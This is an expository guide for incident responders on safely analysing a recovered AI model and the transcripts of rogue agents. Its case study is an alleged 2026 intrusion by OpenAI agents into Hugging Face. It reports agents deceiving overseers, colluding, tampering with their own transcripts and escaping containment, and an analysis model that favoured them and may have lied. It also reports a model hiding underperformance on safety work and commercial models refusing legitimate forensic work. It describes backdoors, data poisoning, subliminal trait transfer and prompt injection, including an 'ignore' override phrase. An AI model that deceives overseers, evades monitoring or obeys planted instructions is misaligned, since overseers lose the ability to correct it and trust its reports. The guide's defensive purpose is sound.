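Suppose a model library scans 1,000 models, of which five have a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

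| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |

If a detector raises about 54 alarms in a library of models and only four or five are real, a flagged model has about an 8% chance of having a backdoor, even though the detector sounds accurate. Across the roughly 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag over 160,000 clean ones.

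A second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged models, would leave about four real alarms and between two and three false ones. These figures hold only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Two detectors that both react to harmless fine-tuning would tend to flag the same clean models.

A model from an intruder's server is more likely to have a backdoor than a random upload is. If the responders put the chance at one in five before testing, an alarm from the same detector would raise it to about 82%, and no alarm would lower it to about 3%. But the one in five and the detector's accuracy on a real attacker's model are both guesses, so the responders shouldn't report the 82% or the 3% as measurements.

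### What the examiner can report

The responders can do a reasonable search without a GPU, and all of it stays at level 2 because the model only produces text. They look through the transcripts for odd phrases that recur in the operator's instructions, compare the model's next-word probabilities with those of the public base model, try Microsoft's extraction method, and feed the model's replies back to it as prompts.

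If investigators find a candidate trigger, they can test it directly by running the same 100 prompts with and without the phrase, on both the suspect model and its base. If the phrase reliably changes only the suspect's behaviour, and the change is harmful, they can report that the model has a backdoor and describe what it does. This result is much stronger evidence than a detector's alarm, but it doesn't show who planted the backdoor or whether the intruder knew about it.

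If nothing turns up, the report might say:

> The model's outputs differ from those of its listed base, mainly in how often it refuses requests. Four searches found no trigger. Similar searches have found most of the fixed trigger phrases that researchers planted in test models, but they can miss topic-based triggers and backdoors designed to avoid detection. These findings apply only to the weights as compressed in the recovered file.

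The report shouldn't call the model clean or free of backdoors. The responders should also keep the containment levels they chose before the search, because failing to find a trigger doesn't justify relaxing them.

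## Reading outputs and logs without being misled

The responders have run the model to see what it can do, but they still have to read 200 transcripts, which are the only record of what it did on other people's machines. The intruder, or an agent with access to the disk, could have altered any of them. Some text can also change the behaviour of the program that displays it, so opening a transcript can cause problems before anyone reads it.

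### Text that acts on the program displaying it

A terminal treats some sequences of characters as instructions instead of displaying them. These control sequences can change colours, move the cursor, erase lines or put text on the clipboard. Transcripts are full of harmless ones, because agents run programs that print in colour. A hostile sequence could overwrite part of the screen, so that the analyst sees a different command from the one in the file.

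Bugs can make this worse. In 2019 an audit paid for by Mozilla found a flaw in iTerm2, a popular Mac terminal, that had existed for at least seven years. It let attackers run commands on a user's computer if the terminal displayed text they had written, such as an entry in a web server's log.

Many people read transcripts in a browser, using a viewer that turns the text into a formatted page. If the text contains an image address, the browser fetches the image, and the owner of the address learns when someone read the transcript and from which network. A badly written viewer may also run scripts in the text. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant write private data into an image address, and the user's browser would then send out the data when it requested the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and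 said it knew of no affected customers.

Other text doesn't appear on the screen. Unicode, the standard list of characters, includes a little-used set of "tag" characters that match those on an ordinary keyboard but are invisible. A file can contain a whole sentence written in them, which a language model can read but a person can't see. Unicode also has characters that reverse the direction of text, which are needed for Arabic and Hebrew. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson (2021) used these to make program code appear on the screen in a different order from the one the computer follows.

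Opening a live link can tell an intruder that someone is investigating and can contaminate the evidence. According to noze, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 controlled the machines they had broken into mainly through more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public service that records every request it receives. An analyst who opened one of those addresses would have added their own visit to the record.

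| Hazard | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Control sequences | Open the file in a viewer that prints them as visible symbols, as `less` does unless someone has changed its settings |
| Images, scripts and formatting | Read the raw text in a plain editor, on a machine with no network connection |
| Invisible and direction-changing characters | Run a script that replaces each one with its code number, and keep the original |
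| Live links | Rewrite addresses so that nothing can open them, for example with "hxxp" for "http" and brackets around the dots |
| Spreadsheet formulas | Import every column as text, because a cell that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula |

The script should mark invisible characters instead of deleting them, because Persian needs some of them to join its letters correctly and an unexpected cluster of them is itself evidence.

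Malware analysts have faced attacks on their own tools for years. In 2014 the security researcher Michał Zalewski found that a malformed file could crash `strings`, a program that lists the readable text in a file, and might let an attacker run code. Analysts often use `strings` first because it seems harmless. In 2021 Moxie Marlinspike, then head of the messaging company Signal, reported flaws in Cellebrite's software, which police forces use to extract data from phones. A single file on a seized phone could take over the software and alter its reports, including earlier reports on other phones.

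Malware laboratories deal with this by updating their tools and running them on a disposable machine, and both precautions also work for transcripts. The responders already have such a machine. They use it to convert the transcripts to marked-up plain text once, and everyone then reads the converted copies.

### More text than people can read

If the 200 transcripts contain a million tokens each, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, they come to 150 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 10,000 hours to read them once, or about five years of full-time work.

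Ordinary software can reduce the amount of text the responders have to read. Some harnesses save the whole conversation again at every step, so the same passage may appear hundreds of times, and removing the repeats loses no information. The responders can then search for the victims' addresses, file transfers and anything that looks like a password. But a search finds only what someone thought to look for, and only if the agent wrote it in a readable form.

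A language model that reads 1,000 tokens a second would take about 56 hours to read all 200 transcripts. METR's investigators at OpenAI had a final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, which would cut that to half a minute. Reading is then no longer the slow part, but someone still has to check whether the model's account is true.

### When the analysis model refuses

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the July attack from logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary. Investigators sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters and matched them against records from Hugging Face's own servers.

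They began with commercial models, which blocked much of the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis involved sending the models many real attack commands, and Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), according to its report *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai had released the model only in mid-June (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own servers, so the attackers' data and the stolen passwords never left the company.

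The investigators used the model to decode the agents' data, which the agents had cut into pieces, compressed and scrambled with a key. Once they had the key, the investigators found four times as many secrets as a simple scan of the logs had. This gain came from undoing the encoding, though Forkast credits the model, and a person who worked out the key would have found the same secrets. The model did save time, and Hugging Face estimates that it finished in hours what would usually take days.

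Even so, Hugging Face had not found every trace. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers in September 2026, was based entirely on public evidence. The agents had stored their programs in almost a million links on a link-shortening service, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The researchers wrote software to follow the chains and decoded more than 80,000 payloads in hundreds of encodings. Hugging Face told them that the payloads duplicated ones it already had, but it had not known about this list of links. The links had stayed online for more than two months, and some contained Hugging Face passwords, which the company had cancelled in July.

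Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. That is harder for a small team. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so even at four bits each it needs about 380 GB of memory, roughly 12 times what the responders' desktop has. The responders could use a smaller model for the first sorting and read more of the material themselves. They could also ask a commercial provider to relax its safeguards for the investigation, as OpenAI did when METR ran into a similar block. But they would have to send the provider the victims' data, which the victims may not allow.

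A model that agrees to read attack logs may also be easier to hijack, as DeepSeek's open-weight models were in CAISI's 2025 tests. GLM-5.2 is much newer and from a different company, so it may do better, but the responders should test whether their chosen model follows planted instructions before relying on it.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Malware authors have begun to include text aimed at AI models that analyze their code. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished piece of malware that someone uploaded to a public scanning service in June 2025. It contained a passage telling any AI model that read the code to ignore its earlier instructions and report finding no malware. Check Point tried the sample on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the instruction.

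Later that year another security company, Koi Security, found a similar passage in a malicious JavaScript package, describing the code as legitimate and already tested. The passage had no function in the program, so its only plausible purpose was to influence an AI scanner. It is unknown whether it ever did. By July 2026 an AI system, Mythos 5, had written such text on its own initiative, planting instructions for other coding assistants during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

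The first known attempts were crude, so their failure is weak evidence about what a careful attacker could do. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. They adapted their method to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

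An update was enough to fix the bug in iTerm2, but prompt injection has no known equivalent fix, because a language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Investigators therefore have to limit what a hijacked model could do. An instruction in a transcript could lead a model with a command line or an internet connection to delete files or send out the victims' passwords, while a model that can only produce text could at worst give a false summary.

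The transcripts may contain hostile instructions even if the intruder never thought about investigators. An agent's transcript includes the web pages, emails and files it read, and any of their authors might have planted text to hijack agents. The analysis model later reads the same text. An instruction aimed at a shopping assistant probably won't affect it, but a general one, such as "ignore everything that follows", could stop it from reporting the rest of the transcript to the investigators.

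The responders should read the analysis model's summary as plain text too, because it may repeat a link, an image address or a control sequence from the transcripts.

### What METR's analysis models got wrong

METR's investigation at OpenAI, which included a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most detailed public account of people using AI to investigate AI. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is roughly $300 a transcript, though the models read each one many times.

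The three investigators ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators could check only selected passages themselves, because the models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

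One very good check tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and had an analysis model look for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated this test on the roughly 285 transcripts it had first supplied, and the result suggested that those transcripts held only about 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, in which the model found the exact commands that posted 93 of the 100 messages and probably the right agent for six more.

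The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These tests worked because each question had a definite answer. Judgements about behaviour were less reliable. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser definitions were about 50%. One analysis model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's first search for deception missed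 the falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

The analysis models' bias in favor of the agents they were reviewing was harder to correct than their mistakes. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, labeled to look like a routine test. The first analysis model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis model to check, and it replied that the first account might have made the act sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it. Both analysis models were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the second review added to the bias of the first.

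GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that the model had lied to protect the other agents, or that reading about their cooperation had made it more inclined to join in. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. One of them wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage but that this kind of oversight looked likely to get harder. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's newer GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

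Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, argues that the investigation was a real-world test of using AI to counter AI, and that the idea "came up short". METR partly concedes this, as it believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors. But it had six days, and says the work would have been impossible in that time without AI. Without AI, METR could realistically have read only a few dozen transcripts and guessed about the rest.

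METR's broad findings deserve more trust than its accounts of individual agents. Hundreds of transcripts support the conclusion that about 700 agents joined the attack, so a few misread ones would hardly change it. An account of a single agent may rest on one model's summary. Findings that something did not happen are weaker still, because they depend on the model not missing it. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts, the credits and the analysis model, so a fault at one company could have affected all of these findings.

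The two investigations also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face worked mainly from records of actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' written reasoning and found that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation is probably better, since many of the agents believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. But it depends on the agents' own account of their reasons, as described by a model that tended to favor them.

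### Whether a model can sway the analyst

METR suspects that its analysis models influenced its investigators' impressions. Experiments on the general public suggest this worry is reasonable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied almost 77,000 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model. A conversation changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

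Knowing that an AI wrote a text may not do much to help readers resist its arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The argument changed the views of all three groups by about the same amount.

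None of these people were trained investigators examining evidence, so the effects may be larger or smaller for investigators. But technical knowledge doesn't always prevent this. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's LaMDA model for offensive language, became convinced through his conversations with it that it was sentient. Google disagreed and later fired him. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

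Research on forensic examiners is closer to the responders' situation. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 examiners the same evidence file but different background information about the case, which affected what they found. Examiners with identical information also disagreed, so bias was only part of the problem. An agent's written reasoning is like background information supplied by the suspect. An analyst who reads there that the victim had authorised a scan will interpret the commands that follow differently.

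A second reader is the usual remedy. There seems to be no trial of this for agent transcripts, but Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) tested it on a similar task, picking out relevant medical studies from their summaries. Single readers missed about 13% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed about 3%. If the two readers' mistakes had been completely unrelated, pairs would have missed slightly under 2%, so adding a second reader achieved most of the possible benefit.

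The benefit of a second reader depends on the two people working separately. METR had three investigators, but they all relied on summaries from the same model, so any slant in those summaries could have influenced all three. The responders' second reader should read the commands and their results before the agent's reasoning, and write down a conclusion before seeing the first reader's.

Investigators questioning a recovered model can agree on the questions beforehand and have someone else read the answers. Whoever talks to the model should not also approve giving it more tools. If the model makes a good argument for relaxing its containment, investigators can record it in their notes, but they should base the decision on tests.

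### A reading procedure

The responders can combine these precautions as follows.

1. Convert every transcript to inert plain text, with control sequences and invisible characters marked and all links disabled. Keep a table that connects each line to the original file.
2. Build a first timeline from records that the agent and the intruder could not edit, such as the victims' server logs and the hosting company's network records.
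3. Remove repeated text, decode whatever ordinary software can decode, and search for known addresses and passwords.
4. Give the transcripts to an analysis model that has no tools and no network connection. Start a new session for each one, so that an instruction in one transcript can't affect the next.
5. Ask for short answers in a fixed form: a line number, a label from a prepared list and an exact quotation. Have a simple program confirm that each quotation appears on that line.
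6. Put the same questions to a second model from a different developer, without showing it the first model's answers. A person reads the passages on which they disagree.
7. Have people check a random sample of the results, including passages that neither model marked.
8. For every important finding, have two people read the original passage and write their conclusions separately.

The program in step 5 will catch an invented quotation, which is one of the easiest errors to miss in a fluent summary, but it can't check whether the model interpreted a real one correctly. Two models from different developers may share faults because they were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is useful evidence but doesn't replace the human checks.

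Those checks need not take long. If a person examines 60 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, by the rule of three (3/60). At ten minutes per answer, this takes ten hours.

The scope of the result depends on which answers the person sampled. For example, the transcripts might contain 100,000 commands, of which the analysis model marks 2,000 as harmful.

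| What a person checks | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random marked commands | All really are harmful | Probably fewer than 100 of the 2,000 are false alarms |
| 60 random unmarked commands | None is harmful | Probably fewer than 4,900 of the other 98,000 are harmful |
| 60 harmful commands that a person found first | The model marked all 60 | The model probably misses fewer than 5% of harmful commands like these |

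The second check is almost useless here, because 4,900 missed commands would be more than twice as many as the model found. The third is much better at revealing omissions. To prepare, someone reads a few transcripts without help and lists the harmful commands in them before seeing the model's answers. The list should include some encoded or badly formatted commands, since a model that finds every plain one may still miss those.

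None of these checks can show that a transcript is accurate, because all 200 come from a disk the intruder controlled. The two models and both readers could agree about an event that never happened. The responders should look for each important action in a record kept elsewhere. If a transcript shows the agent copying a customer database at 03:12, the victim's server should have sent out a large amount of data at about that time.

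The responders should word their findings to reflect how much they could confirm. If the victim's log matches the transcript, they can write that the agent copied the database. If no log survives, they can write only that the transcript records the agent copying it. There is no outside record of the agent's reasons, so if it wrote that it believed the owner had given permission, the responders can quote the sentence but can't report the belief as fact.

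## Reusing outputs as code or training data

The responders now know roughly what the 200 transcripts contain. One colleague wants the team's toolkit to include a network scanner that the agent wrote, and another wants to train an attack detector on the transcripts.

The precautions for reading outputs don't cover running them as code or training on them. Converting transcripts to inert text stops them from doing anything when displayed on a screen, but a scanner whose code appears in them will work again as soon as someone saves it as a program and runs it. A detector trained on the transcripts could also learn patterns that no reader would notice.

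### Flaws in code that a model wrote

Someone may have planted a flaw in the scanner. The intruder could have told the agent to make every tool report to a certain address, or the model could have a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, as a model did in *Sleeper Agents*.

Accidental flaws are more likely than deliberate ones. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) concludes that models tend to put working features ahead of security, and that developers have to check the results thoroughly. Asking for "secure code" helps only sometimes. Models can identify vulnerabilities in code that they or other models wrote, so a review by a second model is an easy first step. The reviewing model should have no tools, in case a comment in the code contains a prompt injection.

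The quality of a model's code can also depend on who the code is for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike changed only a phrase about the customer that was irrelevant to the task. Without such a phrase, 19% of the model's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe flaws. One looked finished but let anyone open the administrator's page. A website for a football fan club had milder problems.

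CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that political training gave certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. The Tibet result is less dramatic than it sounds, because CrowdStrike collected 250 programs for each of 121 wordings. The gap amounts to about 20 programs, and with that many wordings some large gaps will appear by chance. Another language model graded the programs and was 91% accurate on 85 that a person had graded. Still, mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure. A team that tested the model only on neutral tasks would have missed this, so responders shouldn't assume that a model's next script will be good because the last one was.

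### Package names that a model invented

Most scripts rely on packages from public registries such as PyPI, and models sometimes generate the names of packages that don't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these names and can then run code on the machine of anyone who installs the package.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. An earlier study that used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All five newer models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered a package under one of those names could reach users of several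 companies' models.

Few people seem to be registering these invented names so far. Of 2,282 names, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov didn't test small or compressed models like the responders', which may invent names more often.

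An invented package name can spread without any attacker. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces one such name, react-codeshift, which a model apparently made by merging the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name appeared in AI-written instruction files for agents, which people copied into 237 code repositories without checking them. Eriksen registered it in January 2026 so that an attacker couldn't. After the first day, the empty package still got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

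Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have already registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged were already in the Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The responders should check who publishes each package and how long it has existed, or replace the package with one the team already uses.

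### What reading the source can't show

The scanner could be compromised even if a responder reads every line of it and finds nothing wrong. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Thompson described altering one so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this alteration, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source, and every compiler built from that clean source with the altered compiler would still be compromised.

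The equivalent hiding places for the scanner are its language interpreter and the packages it imports. The responders can avoid most of the risk by using their own copies of both instead of anything from the intruder's server. David Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's attack that rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source using a second, unrelated compiler and compares the results. The test works because the two compilers are unlikely to contain the same hidden alteration.

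Training data is like source code, and a model's weights are like the compiled program. Reviewing the data is even less conclusive than reviewing source code, because data can change a model in ways unrelated to its apparent content.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model's outputs can pass on its traits even after filtering. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same original model, on them. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

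Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated traits. The first row below comes from the first paper and the others from the second.

| Trait of the teacher | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves wolves | 10,000 number lists | 8.9% before training | 50.4% |
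| Cheats at chess | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% before training | 58.3% |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | 0% on prompts without one | 23.5% |
| Counts letters well | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% before training | 59.8% |
| Counts letters well, but the student has a different base | Answers to unrelated instructions | 9.8% before training | 9.5% |

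The French trait is a backdoor, and it passed into a nine-billion-parameter model through data that contained no names and no French.

The filters failed because there was no forbidden word to remove. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to write the same numbers pushes its activations in the same direction, making it more likely to prefer cats too. Cancelling the shift in the teacher while leaving the instruction in place almost eliminated the effect.

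This would also explain why the two models usually need the same base. Different models represent ideas differently, so a shift that accounts for the numbers in one may be unrelated to cats in another. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and the last row of the table shows the same result for letter counting.

Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favoured a particular animal only paraphrased existing text. Strict filtering ensured that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but student models trained on them still became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it.

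But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. It also weakened when the student's instructions in the test differed from those in training. The student that had mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 19.9% of the time after they changed the name in its instructions from Qwen to ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with adapters. This limitation gives the responders little protection, because a small team would normally train an adapter.

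The chess and French students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain far more information than the text alone. The responders' detector would not have those probabilities. With text alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as many number lists and peaked at 17.0%. *Beyond Owls* says it has not established whether such transfer matters in commercial training, where datasets are much larger and more varied.

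Training a different base model from the one that produced the data is a good precaution but doesn't guarantee safety. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that passed a hidden preference between unrelated model families and survived all 11 data defences tested. Questioning the trained models directly exposed the simple version of the attack every time, but it also raised false suspicion about an untouched model about 30% of the time. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

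### Training on harmful or poisoned examples

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

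How often misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on 12 open models, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

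*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families it tested. Two were GPT models and the other two were open models with more than 200 billion parameters, so the finding is compatible with the lower risk that a nine-billion-parameter model appears to have.

Mixing good examples into bad training data can hide the misalignment it causes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to answer in a Python template, which resembled the bad training examples. Some misalignment remained even with only 5% insecure code, and when a model was trained on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones. A similar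 prompt also drew out misalignment after training on the insecure code for teaching, which had looked harmless in the original study. Anyone who trains a model on attack transcripts should therefore test it on prompts that resemble them.

An intruder who expected someone to train on the transcripts could plant examples in them, and wouldn't need many. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents worked on the largest models even though these had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the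 poison made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. If the responders' transcripts contain a million tokens each, that much poisoned text would fit in less than half of one transcript.

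Writing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. These objections apply less to the responders, who would probably deploy the detector straight after fine-tuning it.

The most important difference for the responders is that all these experiments trained a model to write text like its examples, whereas a detector learns only to label the transcripts it reads. A detector should therefore be much less likely to imitate the agent, but this is an inference, since none of these studies tested detectors. The protection would disappear if the recovered model wrote the labels or explanations, because the detector would then be learning to imitate that model's outputs.

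### Transcripts that enter training data by accident

A transcript can become training data without anyone deciding to use it. Someone may publish an extract in a blog post that a developer's web crawler later collects, or leave the files in a company folder that a colleague uses to fine-tune an office assistant. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that early versions of the model sometimes brought up details of fictional scenarios from one of the company's safety experiments, because published transcripts of the experiment had entered the training data.

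A canary string is a long random identifier that authors put in a document so that developers can search for it and leave the document out of training. It also provides a test, because a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on something that contained it.

A canary string works only if developers filter for it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce a well-known canary string. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter on canary strings and uses other methods to remove test questions. Those methods may work well for known tests, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to catch the transcript of an intrusion. A model that recites the string might also have learned it from a discussion about canary strings, so the recital doesn't prove that the model was trained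 on a particular document.

Canaries are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add. The responders should put two in every file: a widely used one that developers may already filter, and a new one that exists only in this case's files. If a future model can complete the new one, the files have leaked. Both should appear at the top of the file and in every excerpt, since someone who copies one page will leave out the header. A screenshot or translation may still lose them, and they won't stop someone who wants to train on the transcripts.

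### Rules for the recovered material

| Output | Quote it | Run it | Train a detector on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and their results | Yes, with links disabled and passwords removed | Only in the level 3 virtual machine | Yes, without passwords or personal data |
| The scanner and other scripts | Short extracts | Only in the level 3 virtual machine, to learn what they do | Yes, as text |
| The agent's written reasoning | Yes, as the agent's own account | Nothing to run | No |
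| The recovered model's answers in tests | Yes, with the settings that produced them | Same as the scripts | No |
| An analysis model's summaries | Only after a person checks them against the transcript | Nothing to run | No |

The scanner stays out of the toolkit. If its method is useful, a responder can describe it in a page of plain English, and a colleague who hasn't seen the code can write a new tool from that description. For a few hundred lines of code, this may take less time than reviewing the original thoroughly enough to trust it.

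The agent's reasoning is poor training data for the detector, even apart from the risk of hidden patterns. The detector will probably have to work from a victim's server logs, which record commands but not reasoning.

The responders can train the detector as follows.

1. Choose a base model from a different family than the recovered model. If the transcripts show that a commercial model wrote some of them, avoid its relatives too. A small model that outputs only a score is safer than one that writes text. A simple classifier that counts words has no base model at all, and may turn out to be good enough.
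2. Have people assign the labels, following the reading procedure they already used.
3. Collect harmless examples in the same format by giving ordinary administrative tasks to an unrelated model in the intruder's harness. Otherwise the detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the harness.
4. Train on 160 of the transcripts and test on the other 40, without splitting any transcript between the two groups. If the detector catches all 40, it probably misses fewer than 7.5% of attacks like these, by the rule of three. Attacks by other people need a separate test.
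5. List the phrases that are much more common in the harmful examples. Add each one to 100 harmless excerpts and remove it from harmful ones. If the scores change sharply, the detector has learned the phrase instead of the attack.
6. Give the detector no tools and let it only raise alerts for a person to check. Store the hashes of its training files with it, so that if the responders later discover that the intruder had edited some of the transcripts, they will know whether to withdraw it.

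## Cleaning up, sharing and publishing

On July 19, 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model regained administrator access to the company's package service using files that earlier agents had left there. The earlier agents had stolen the key that the service used to sign access tokens. The files contained key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens, and were in a part of the service's cache that anyone could read without a password. OpenAI found that the new agents had decrypted the key and made an administrator token, which the service accepted.

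The new agents ran a different model and were taking a separate test. The files were enough without any cooperation between the two groups. The new agents could also make new tokens whenever they needed them, so they had no reason to hide a program on the service. A search for hidden programs would therefore have missed the danger.

OpenAI had not cleaned up after this theft because it did not yet know about it. It had rebuilt the service on July 6 after an earlier break-in. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed that day, but an agent got through about 35 hours later. The research model had also trained while the first message board was available, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication, which rebuilding a server doesn't undo.

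### Decontamination in order

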